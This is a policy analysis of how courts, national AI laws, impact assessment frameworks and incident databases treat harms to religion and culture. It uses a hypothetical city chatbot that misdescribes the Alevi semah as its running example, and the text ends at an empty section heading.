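The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has been more tolerant of religious-insult laws than the UN committee. It applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the states concerned. Article 10 of the Convention protects expression but permits restrictions necessary to protect the rights of others. The court also allows national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, which is wide on religious matters because European countries differ so much about them.

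In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), an arts association in Innsbruck planned six showings of Werner Schroeter's film *Das Liebeskonzil*, which portrays God as senile, Jesus as feeble-minded and Mary as immoral. The Catholic diocese complained, and the Austrian authorities seized the film before the public could see it, under a law against disparaging religious doctrines. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the seizure by six votes to three. It held that states may protect believers' religious feelings against "gratuitously offensive" expression, and gave weight to the Catholic majority in the Tyrol. Nobody would have seen the film without choosing to, which under Feinberg's test would make the offence a weak ground for a ban. The court's reliance on the Catholic majority is more troubling, because it gives the feelings of large groups more protection than those of small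 ones.

*E.S. v. Austria* (2018) concerned a minority faith, Islam. A speaker at seminars run by the far-right Freedom Party's education institute had referred to Muhammad's marriage to Aisha and suggested that he had paedophilic tendencies. An Austrian court fined her €480, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this did not violate her freedom of expression. It accepted the Austrian courts' view that her remarks were value judgements without a sufficient factual basis, went beyond objective debate, and could stir up prejudice and threaten religious peace.

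A year later the court ruled the other way in *Tagiyev and Huseynov v. Azerbaijan* (2019). The two men had written and published a newspaper article that praised European values and made harsh remarks about Islam and Muhammad. An Azerbaijani court convicted them of inciting religious hatred and sentenced them to three and four years in prison. The charge is an example of the manoeuvre von Kessler describes, since a prosecution over remarks about a faith took the form of protecting people from hatred. The Strasbourg court held that religious groups must tolerate others denying their beliefs and even spreading doctrines hostile to them, as long as the speaker does not incite hatred or intolerance. It also faulted the national judges for adopting an expert report's conclusion that the article was incitement instead of analysing the text and its context themselves.

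The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022) was Doda, a pop singer. Referring to the Bible, she had told a news website that it was hard to believe something written by "someone wasted from drinking wine and smoking some weed" (quoted in Jaskula, 2024). After two private individuals complained, a Warsaw court fined her 5,000 zlotys for offending their religious feelings, according to ROL Platform's *Pop musician’s conviction for blasphemy violated the Convention*. The European Court ruled by six votes to one that Poland had violated the Convention. It found that her words could shock some people but did not incite hatred or religious intolerance, and that the Polish courts had not properly examined their context. It accepted that Poland had a wide margin of appreciation but ruled that the country had overstepped it.

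It is hard to find one rule that fits these cases. In 1994, gratuitous offence to a majority was enough for a ban, while Doda won because she had not incited hatred. Yet she and the seminar speaker had both mocked a founding figure or text of a major religion, and both had been fined. The judgments can be reconciled if the court mainly checks whether national judges weighed the context and gave adequate reasons. It thought the Austrian judges had done so and the Polish and Azerbaijani judges had not. States then have a fairly stable procedure to follow, but a supplier still can't work out which sentence about Muhammad or the Bible is acceptable. A council that tried to rate severity by wounded religious feeling would have the same problem.

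### AI laws that name national values

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The next item requires them to prevent discrimination based on, among other things, ethnicity and belief. This second duty could in principle protect an Alevi in China, but the first protects the state's own list of values, and only the authorities can say whether an answer respects it.

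China has since repeated the first duty in its rules for AI companions, which are services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026. Providers may not generate content that "violates socialist core values" or "conducts illegal religious activities", and their training data must comply with those values too. An earlier draft also called for data that "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", but Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* doubted that companies could turn this into concrete steps. Before launch, providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which enforces the rules with the police ministry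 and other bodies. In serious cases, they can close the service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). These rules don't cover a question-and-answer service like the council's, but the 2023 rules do.

Russia has gone furthest towards testing AI models against values defined by the state. Its law on large AI models took effect on September 1, 2026, and covers models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for a model that meets conditions on Russian ownership and data storage and conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that a presidential decree already lists those values and that the plan is to turn the list into a benchmark. Companies and business associations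 had criticised the bill, but the law kept a general principle of "consideration and respect" for these values, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

In late November 2026, Russia's digital ministry published draft rules for testing whether AI models conform to traditional values, described in TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would do the testing, and the federal government would pay for it. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would then give the model set tasks and judge its answers against reference data, partly using other neural networks as evaluators. The rules are due to take effect on March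 1, 2027. They differ from a scheme reported in August, in which several accredited laboratories would have done the testing and the ministry would have made the final decision.

BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported in August that the test would be voluntary for developers and that passing it would open the way to state support and public contracts. Foreign models remain legal, but the government may restrict some uses to sovereign or national models, probably starting with state information systems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the list of restricted uses could be longer. A developer who wants to sell to schools or ministries may then have little choice but to take the test.

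Vladimir Putin has argued that a model trained on foreign values suggests them to its users without their noticing, TV Rain reports. This resembles the worry about the teenager whom the chatbot steers towards the majority's doctrine. But Russia's remedy is to test whether the model suggests the official values instead, and a Russian teenager who doubts those values would be no freer. The institute can also mark a model down for departing from the reference data without finding anyone whom the answer has harmed.

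The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since March 2026, has milder wording. It states as a principle that AI activities must comply with "Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values", but its list of prohibited acts mentions neither culture nor religion, so it is unclear what a breach of the principle alone would involve. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement and must also issue a national ethics framework, which state agencies must follow when they use AI. The framework's aims include preventing harm to people's "honour, dignity, and spiritual life", so the victims are people. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to recognising non-material harm as supporters of counting such harms would define it, although much depends on how the ministry interprets "spiritual life".

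Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a member of Kazakhstan's parliament, presented the country's AI bill by warning that chatbots popular with young people "lack our national values and worldview foundations", as quoted in Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control*, and called this a matter of national security. The law itself, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no such values. It prohibits discrimination by religious affiliation or belief and makes owners responsible for ensuring that a system's outputs comply with Kazakh law. The owners' duty could still matter for religion, because any rule on religious insult elsewhere in Kazakh law would also apply to a chatbot's answers.

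These laws are good evidence that governments will use AI rules to promote an official culture. They are weaker evidence that counting harm to belief leads governments to do this, since neither Russia nor China began by assessing what happened to believers, and both controlled speech long before they regulated AI. The danger for an assessment is vague wording. A row headed "harm to national culture" would give officials the power that Russia's draft gives its testers. A row that requires assessors to name a group of people and a specific loss would be harder to misuse.

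### Testing a complaint

Staff can ask four questions about any complaint that an AI system has harmed a belief:

1. Which people are worse off, and what have they lost? "Alevism" is not an answer, but a family, a pupil or a congregation could be.
2. Would the loss remain if nobody had taken offence?
3. Would staff record the same harm if it fell on a different faith, or on people with none?
4. After the proposed correction, could people still criticise the faith, reinterpret it or leave it?

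A harm belongs in the assessment if staff can name the people and the loss and answer yes to the other three questions. The first question focuses on persons, as resolution 16/18 does, and the second uses Feinberg's distinction between harm and offence. The third and fourth apply the Human Rights Committee's limits on religious-insult laws.

A devout person may object that this separates her from her belief in a way that makes no sense to her. An insult to a saint may hurt her as an insult to her mother would, even if she loses nothing else. The questions exclude that injury, which is a real drawback. But a form that counted it would also have to count the Sunni association's pain at seeing Alevi worship described as Islamic, and staff could not honour both.

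Suppose a group of Alevis asks to rent a hall for a cem, their communal ceremony, and the owner asks the council's chatbot about Alevis. The chatbot replies that Alevi teaching has little basis in the Qur'an and that many Sunni scholars do not accept the cem as worship. It also repeats an old slander, that Alevis put out the candles during the ceremony and hold an orgy. The owner refuses the booking and gives no reason.

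The statement about the Qur'an is a judgement on doctrine. An Alevi elder may find it deeply hurtful, but he loses nothing that staff could record, and a rule against such statements would also silence Alevis who criticise Sunni teaching. Under the third question, however, staff should record unequal treatment by a public authority if the city's chatbot judges Alevi theology but never anyone else's. They can correct this by having the chatbot attribute disputed religious claims to the people who make them, for every faith. The statement about Sunni scholars already does this and can stay.

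The slander counts as a harm under all four questions. The congregation has lost a place to worship, and would have lost it even if no Alevi ever learned what the chatbot wrote. Staff would record the same harm if the lie concerned Sunnis or atheists, and removing the lie would not stop anyone from criticising Alevi beliefs. The slander would still fail the Rabat test, because neither the supplier nor the council meant to incite anyone. The assessor can clearly record it as a harm even though a prosecutor would have no case.

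A benchmark of official values could penalise an answer that is accurate and harms nobody. If the officials' reference answer said that all Alevis are Muslims, a model would lose marks for reporting that Alevis disagree about this.

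## What current AI impact assessments ask about culture and belief

Staff who decide that a harm belongs in an assessment need a place on the form to record it. Suppose the council's chatbot does two kinds of harm. It tells everyone who asks that the semah is a folk dance, and it steers a doubting teenager towards the majority's doctrine.

Staff could try to record both harms with any of six main instruments. Two are assessments required by law in the EU and Canada, but neither law covers this chatbot. The other four are voluntary and have room for both harms, though mostly under headings written for other subjects.

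### Which assessments the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that use AI to judge customers. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets a benefit, examining asylum claims and marking students' work. Answering general questions about religion is not on the list. A council that uses an AI system to answer such questions therefore has no duty under Article 27 to assess how the answers affect Alevis, though the supplier must make sure residents know they are dealing with a machine.

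A state school that used the same product to mark pupils' work on folk dances, including the semah, would have that duty, but it has not yet taken effect. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, postponed it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the sections of the Act that include Article 27. The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers are meant to follow. *AI Omnibus*, from the civil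 society group ECNL, criticises the postponement for delaying protection that people need against harmful AI.

The European Union also changed how organisations may fill in the assessment. Many already carry out a data protection impact assessment, and they may now copy parts of it or refer to it wherever it meets an obligation under Article 27. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the rest. These shortcuts suit privacy better than culture. A data protection assessment would cover a supplier that secretly recorded which residents asked about Alevi worship, but probably not a false description of the semah, because a description of a dance contains nobody's personal data. The amendment does not excuse that gap, but a school that starts from its old privacy paperwork may not notice it. Much will depend on whether the AI Office includes religion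 and culture in the questionnaire.

In Canada, federal departments must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It does not cover the chatbot, because a city is not a federal department and an answer about the semah is not an administrative decision. It would apply if the immigration department used the product to help decide whether to give an Alevi elder a visa to lead ceremonies in Toronto.

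Among the voluntary instruments, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) fits the council's situation best, because the UN's cultural agency wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI. It implements a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a method for companies and public bodies to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The part of HUDERIA that analyses risks in context is called COBRA. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also has an AI treaty. States that join it must meet its baseline for managing risks and impacts, but they can use a method other than HUDERIA.

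The remaining two are the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard on AI impact assessment. Buyers can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. UNESCO suggests sending its questions to bidders, using their answers to choose a supplier, and turning the findings into contract terms. If a contract obliged the supplier to correct a false description of the semah within a week, Alevis would gain a protection that neither the EU nor Canada requires.

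### Where staff could enter the harm

UNESCO's form mentions religion and language, but as ways of grouping people. Officials must say whether the project team is diverse in religion, language and other respects. They must also say whether anyone has tested the system with different groups, including religious and language groups, and whether it was less accurate for some of them. The chatbot could pass that test and still be wrong about the semah, since it gives a Sunni, an atheist and an Alevi the same wrong answer.

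The European Union took a similar approach to sensitive data, which includes data about religious belief. Its amendments let suppliers process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk list, the new article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. A supplier may therefore check whether its chatbot serves Alevis worse than other users, but this article does not require it to.

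The natural place for the semah would be the sustainability section of the UNESCO form. That section opens by citing the 2021 recommendation, which calls for continuous assessment of "human, social, cultural, economic and environmental impacts", but every question that follows concerns the environment. Officials must say whether anyone has carried out an environmental impact assessment, how much power the system consumes, whether it will encourage people to use more resources, and what will happen to the old hardware. The section ends with a table of possible harms, where the examples are habitat destruction and increased fossil fuel production.

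No other section fills the gap. The questions on safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and public awareness include none about harm to a culture or a faith. Staff would have to make use of questions that UNESCO wrote for other purposes:

- **Human rights.** In the initial screening, officials must say whether the system could affect fundamental rights. The examples are dignity, freedom of expression and a fair trial, but staff could add freedom of religion.
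- **Representational harm.** This is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out, and it appears as an example in the table for fairness. The semah fits best here. However, the example concerns the psychological well-being of users, such as people whom a translation system misgenders, and many Alevis who lose something when a festival books the semah will never have used the chatbot.
- **Over-reliance.** Under human oversight, officials must consider whether people could rely on the system so heavily that they lose some of their autonomy. The teenager's case could go here.

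In an annex, UNESCO also tells officials to account for less tangible and cumulative effects, such as changes in how people perceive groups that face discrimination, and to link these effects to the groups concerned as far as possible. An assessor can rely on this passage to include the semah in the assessment, but one in a hurry could answer every question without thinking of it.

HUDERIA is better in this respect because it gives belief and culture their own headings. The Council of Europe lists 17 areas of concern in the COBRA model. Area 6 covers thought, conscience, religion and belief, and includes a warning that AI can compromise people's autonomy in matters of belief by "subtly shaping perceptions". This describes the teenager's case almost exactly. Area 11 covers arts, sciences, culture and language, including the ability of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their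 culture, which would cover the semah. But the risks listed under it are about intellectual property, inaccurate data, critical thinking and research ethics. The Council of Europe adds that such risks can reduce the diversity of human expression, but gives no example of a community losing a practice or its meaning.

A companion list matches these areas with sectors, so the prompts staff get depend on who uses the chatbot. The Council of Europe links public education and access to information with both belief and culture, so a teacher's question about the semah would lead staff to consider both. It links healthcare with belief but not culture, which still covers a nurse who prepares an Alevi patient's body incorrectly. It links information technology and networks with culture but not belief, and policing with neither, even though religious profiling is one of the risks named in Area 6. The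 list is illustrative, so staff may add what is missing.

The binding instruments contain fewer prompts about culture and belief. Under Article 27, the school would have to describe the specific risks of harm to the people and groups that its marking system is likely to affect. Article 27 does not mention culture, but the EU Charter protects freedom of religion and commits the EU to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, so the school could enter the semah as a matter of fundamental rights. Canada's questionnaire has no question about culture either. An official could record the elder's case under rights and freedoms, or under equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, and explain it in a text box.

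NIST distinguishes harm to individuals, groups and society, and gives discrimination as its example of harm to a group. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI adds "homogenization", but the concern there is that uniform outputs may be wrong or lead to bad decisions. NIST does not discuss what a community loses when everyone gets the same account of its rite. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's management standard for AI, includes norms, traditions, culture and values among its examples of what an AI system may affect in society. Of all these instruments, it offers the clearest place to record effects on the semah, though it leaves the organisation to work out what counts as damage.

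### How staff would rate it

UNESCO adapted its ratings from the United Nations criteria of scale, scope and remediability, and added likelihood. For each harm, staff choose one level on each of four scales:

- Gravity: moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic.
- Timescale: short-term, medium-term, long-term, intergenerational.
- Remediability: very low, low, medium, high.
- Likelihood: low, medium, high, very high.

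They also describe who is affected, directly or indirectly. The form has no question about culture, but some of these levels suit cultural harm well. "Intergenerational", for example, fits a rite that grandparents can no longer pass on as worship. Under the definitions of gravity, a significant and lasting degradation of the "integrity of communal life" is critical, while a temporary one is serious.

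Suppose one member of staff expects the older meaning of the semah to disappear once the current teachers die. She rates the harm as critical, intergenerational and very low in remediability. Her colleague thinks the festival bookings are a passing fashion and rates the harm as serious, short-term and medium in remediability. Both have followed the instructions, since UNESCO does not define its timescales in years and acknowledges that severity varies with the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". UNESCO asks teams to justify each rating at length, so a reader could at least see that the two disagree about how long the change will last.

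UNESCO has no formula for combining the ratings, so staff cannot dismiss a grave harm by multiplying its severity by a low probability. UNESCO tells them to prioritize the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy after a delay.

The Council of Europe uses the same components in HUDERIA but lets each team choose its own rating method. It also adds the "level of exposure", the proportion of a group that the system harms, which is particularly useful for small communities. If the new meaning of the semah affects nearly all the Alevis in the city, their exposure is close to 100%, however few they are. Teams should also consider whether other systems with similar functions add to the harm, such as other chatbots that repeat the same description.

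COBRA's examples are less helpful about time. The Council of Europe's example of a short-term effect is a municipal housing office's chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. Its example of a long-term effect is a system that sorts visa and citizenship applications by risk. Staff who followed this pattern might mark their own chatbot as short-term because each conversation takes a few minutes, even though the semah could take years to change.

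Canada's assessment produces a single score. Each answer about risk carries points, and the system is assigned one of four levels based on its percentage of the maximum points, with Level IV starting above 75%. If a department has enough safeguards, its score is reduced by 15%. The elder's religious freedom is one item in a total that also reflects the type of data and the design of the project. Even the worst rating for that item adds only a few points, so a serious but narrow harm may leave the level unchanged.

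### Who reads the result, and what must follow

A project team can dismiss a harm before anyone outside the team has considered it. In HUDERIA's usual order, the team does its own research, rates the likely impacts, and then decides how much further work the system needs. If the impacts look insignificant or unlikely, the Council of Europe allows the process to end there. Consultation with affected people comes later and is optional. Staff who know the semah only as a dance might rate the harm as insignificant and stop the assessment without consulting the Alevis who could have corrected them. HUDERIA includes an exercise in which team members reflect on how their own background limits what they notice, but this too comes after the decision to continue.

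UNESCO puts consultation earlier. Officials plan it during scoping. They must consider who has the least power to influence the system and say how much difference people's answers will make. If staff write that Alevi associations may comment but cannot change anything, the associations can decide whether the meeting is worth attending.

If a harm stays in the assessment, the Council of Europe prefers avoiding it, then mitigation, then restoration, with compensation as the last resort. The council could avoid the harm by correcting the description before launch, or reduce it by asking Alevi associations to check a sample of answers each month. If festivals had already turned the rite into a show, the council could try to restore its meaning by paying older Alevis to teach it as worship. It is unclear what sum would compensate for the loss.

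The instruments differ more in their consequences than in their questions:

| Instrument | Legal force | Who reads the result | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Impact Assessment | Voluntary | The buyer, and the public if the government publishes it | Nothing by law, but officials should state when they would stop the system and how they would provide redress |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | The project team, and others if it shares the findings | Nothing by law, but the team should write a mitigation plan and review it |
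| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Binding for certain users and uses from 2 December 2027 | The national market surveillance authority | The user must set out what it will do if the harm occurs, but a bad finding does not itself prohibit use |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Binding on federal departments for administrative decisions | The public, because departments must publish the results | Safeguards that increase with the level, such as outside review and a final decision by a person |
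| NIST framework | Voluntary | The organisation that uses it | Nothing by law |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | The organisation, and customers to whom it shows the result | Nothing by law |

Reviews after launch may not correct a bad rating. The Council of Europe recommends repeating the assessment throughout a system's life, and warns that cultural shifts can make a model less accurate by leaving its training data out of date. With the semah, the model influences the culture instead. Suppose festivals keep booking the semah as a folk dance because the chatbot calls it one. More performances would match the chatbot's description each year, so a reviewer who checked only accuracy might conclude that the chatbot was getting better.

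### Proposals to ask about culture directly

Several bodies want assessors to consider culture explicitly. Xanthaki, the UN Special Rapporteur who complained that AI's effects on cultural rights had been neglected, argues for this in her 2025 report to the General Assembly (A/80/278). A 2026 United Nations study on AI, cultural rights and the right to development and UNESCO's expert group on AI and culture also support it. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, has called for AI to undergo cultural impact assessments, which planners already use for projects on land.

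These proposals could lead to either new questions in existing forms or a separate assessment. New questions would be quick to add. UNESCO already cites cultural impacts at the start of its sustainability section and would only need to add a question about them there. The Council of Europe could add an example to Area 11 about a community that loses control over the meaning of a rite. The EU's AI Office could include freedom of religion and cultural diversity in its questionnaire without any change to the Act. But new questions would apply only to systems that organisations already assess, and the EU's list still excludes the chatbot.

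A separate cultural assessment could cover systems like the chatbot and give Alevis time to explain how the semah works. It would also need a rule for when it is required. A rule that covered every system that mentions a culture would include almost every general-purpose chatbot. A narrower rule could cover systems that a public body uses to describe minorities or teach children about them, which would include the council's chatbot but not one that only renews parking permits. A separate assessment also makes double counting more likely, because staff could enter the same injury in both reports.

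### Cost and vagueness

The objection about cost has become stronger as governments try to simplify their AI rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. She criticizes the Act's general burden, not cultural assessment, but a further duty would add to that burden. UNESCO also considered length when it designed its form, describing the field of AI assessments as "already rather crowded" and existing human rights models as often too detailed and too large. A supplier that sells one chatbot to two hundred cities could hardly meet with every religious community in each.

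Supporters can reply that the amount of work should depend on the risk, as it does in HUDERIA, where the Council of Europe explicitly aims to avoid a heavy process for low-risk systems. A local council that buys a chatbot for parking permits could answer a question about culture in one line. If it buys a chatbot to explain minorities to teachers and nurses, checking what the chatbot says about them is part of testing whether it works. Alevi readers would find factual errors as well as cultural ones.

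This reply leaves out who does the checking. If the council asks volunteers at a cem house to read hundreds of answers, and to repeat the work whenever the supplier replaces the model, the budget may show almost no cost because the Alevis are working unpaid. Paying them would raise the assessment's recorded cost, but the budget would more accurately reflect the work involved.

Opponents also say that "harm to culture" is too vague for a form. They argue that a supplier could not know when it had done enough, and that an official could use the phrase to protect the majority's taste. Existing forms are open to the same complaint. UNESCO asks officials to judge degradation of "moral integrity" without defining it, and the Council of Europe includes freedom of thought but acknowledges debate over what it covers. These examples are still a poor reason to add another vague term, especially to the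 EU's assessment, which a public authority will read.

Better wording would solve some of the problem. If the form includes the question "Could the system harm local culture?", staff can write "no" and nobody can show that they are wrong. The council could instead require staff to list the religious and cultural practices that the chatbot will describe, name the people who checked each description, and report any unresolved objections. A reviewer could then call the Alevi association and ask whether anyone there had read the answer about the semah.

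## How risk catalogues and incident databases record these harms

Before rating how likely a harm is, council staff might check how often it has happened elsewhere in a risk catalogue, which describes harms AI could cause, or an incident database, which collects reports of harms attributed to AI. Some catalogues and databases have a category for damage to culture. But the totals that researchers publish from the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, have no such category, so staff looking in those totals for a case like the semah would probably find nothing.

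### From a report to a total

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the AI Incident Database. A harm passes through five steps before it appears in a total:

1. Someone submits a report, usually a news article.
2. An editor decides whether it describes an incident.
3. A human annotator or a language model assigns the harm to one or more categories.
4. In some schemes, a person or a model also rates its severity.
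5. Researchers add up the results and publish them.

Many harms to culture are never reported. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found that more than 99% of the database's reports were in English, and that Turkish was not among the ten other languages. They also expect newsworthy harms to be over-represented. Even people who see a harm may not report it, because they may lack the words to describe it, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) note in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Others may not notice the harm. A resident who has never heard of the semah, for example, has no reason to question an answer that calls it a folk dance.

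Incident database editors are more accommodating. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. They accept some harms that nobody could observe in any one person. For example, they list an allegation that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. They admit these incidents are the hardest to analyse and compare, but an editor could accept the semah case on the same basis.

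### Tangible and intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase work on a classification scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The scheme requires four elements: an entity, a harm or potential harm that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. CSET divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, and therefore "observable, verifiable, and definitive", such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm generally cannot be observed directly, although its consequences sometimes can. Examples include psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation and "loss of trust or belief". This phrase could cover a loss of religious faith, but it may mean only a loss of confidence.

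Users of the scheme can add their own categories, so CSET could have included culture. When its researchers applied the scheme to the AI Incident Database, they instead chose three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They chose these partly because they occurred relatively often in the database. This is a sensible use of annotators' time, but harms that are rare in the database because the English-language press seldom covers them go uncounted.

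CSET's rules do make intangible harms to groups easier to record. Annotators need only be able to describe the affected group, for instance by its religion, whereas a tangible harm must affect a potentially identifiable victim. Alevis would therefore qualify without anyone naming a particular Alevi. But the annotators do not separate intangible harms that happened from those that could have happened, because the reports seldom contain enough detail.

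The resulting figures for religion are small. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 11 incidents of differential treatment by religion, compared with 43 by race and 21 by sex. In an earlier round of CSET coding, also in the database, 7 incidents involved harm that fell unevenly by religion. These are counts of incidents, not victims, and annotators have coded only part of the database, 214 of more than 750 incidents by 2024.

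The figure of 11 also measures discrimination, which is narrower than harm to belief. If a hall owner refuses a booking because a chatbot repeated a slander about Alevis, an annotator could count that as differential treatment. Everyone who asks about the semah gets the same false description, so that would probably not count unless the annotator noticed that the chatbot described other faiths' rites more accurately. The doubting teenager's case would not count either if the chatbot steered users of every background towards the majority's doctrine.

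### Thirteen categories in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists the ten that derive from CSET's work. Five are tangible: physical harm, financial loss, damage to property, damage to infrastructure, and damage to the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, privacy infringement, differential treatment, harm to democratic norms, and violations of human and civil rights. The initiative later added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

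None of the 13 categories is specifically about culture, religion or identity. A violation of religious freedom could go under human and civil rights, and a slander under toxic content. Psychological harm could include an Alevi's distress at seeing the semah in a gym lesson, but not the community's loss of a rite. Judging by its name, epistemic harm concerns what people know or believe, so the teenager's case might fit there, though perhaps not if the chatbot steered him using only true statements.

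The tool's two-step process makes a missing category more serious. As Mylius describes it, the model first summarises the reports and identifies harms in the listed categories, then rates their severity from this structured information alone. A loss that fits no listed category therefore receives no severity rating. Mylius excluded the original articles' commentary from the second step because it had contributed to errors. For cultural harm, though, that commentary may include the only explanation of why the semah is not a folk dance.

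In the published results, the Negligible rating includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An incident that gravely damaged a rite but caused no other harm could therefore get the lowest rating in all 13 categories. A reader could not tell whether the model had rated the damage as small or had not assessed it at all.

The ratings are imprecise. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more variation in qualitative categories. The initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. For intangible harm, matching human agreement is a weak standard, because Hoffmann and Frase found that their human annotators often disagreed about it.

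### Schemes with room for culture

AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, has the most suitable category. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into nine types and 69 specific harms. One is "cultural dispossession", defined as the intentional or unintentional erasure of "cultural goods and values", such as ways of speaking or expressing humour, or their inappropriate reuse in other cultures. This would cover both the semah's loss of meaning as worship and its appearance at a festival as entertainment, though the definition does not specify who decides what is inappropriate.

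A neighbouring category, "Breach of ethics/values/norms", is riskier than cultural dispossession because it can record the majority's offence without requiring that anything has been erased or misused. It includes any "actual or perceived violation" of a society's established values, so a conservative Sunni association could use it to report that a chatbot had described Alevi worship as Islamic.

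Under AIAAIC's rules, a harm is actual if the articles or other sources explicitly say that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. A journalist's wording can therefore determine whether an annotator records the harm in the semah case as actual or potential. The working group tested the scheme with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, but had not yet tried it with outsiders. The scheme has no severity scale, so a total for cultural dispossession would count a lost language and a clumsy advertisement equally.

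*Impact on cultural diversity risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks, describes the risk that AI systems homogenise culture by over-representing some cultures and suppressing the languages, viewpoints and institutions of other groups. IBM's example is that AI in reading apps and online bookshops may follow established tastes and leave out unconventional writing. The entry has no count or severity rating. Staff could use it during scoping as a reminder to consider culture, but not to estimate how likely the harm is.

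The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a broader definition of an AI incident than its coding of incidents reflects. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four groups of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting certain rights, and "harm to property, communities or the environment". Harm to the semah can be counted under "communities". The text of the EU's AI Act that Perset and Aranda reproduce has a similar list for serious incidents, but its last group mentions only property and the environment.

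The OECD chose the phrase "series of events" to allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. Its list of harm types has no entry for culture, although harm to the public interest includes damage to the social fabric of communities.

The table shows the closest category in each scheme for three of the harms.

| Scheme | The semah becomes a folk dance | A chatbot steers a doubting teenager | A slander costs Alevis a hall |
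|---|---|---|---|
| CSET coding | Detrimental content, as misinformation | Harm to rights | Differential treatment |
| MIT tracker | No clear category | Epistemic harm, or human and civil rights | Differential treatment |
| AIAAIC | Cultural dispossession | Coercion/manipulation | Discrimination |
| OECD definition | Harm to communities | Violation of human rights | Violation of human rights |

### An incident that loses its cultural harm

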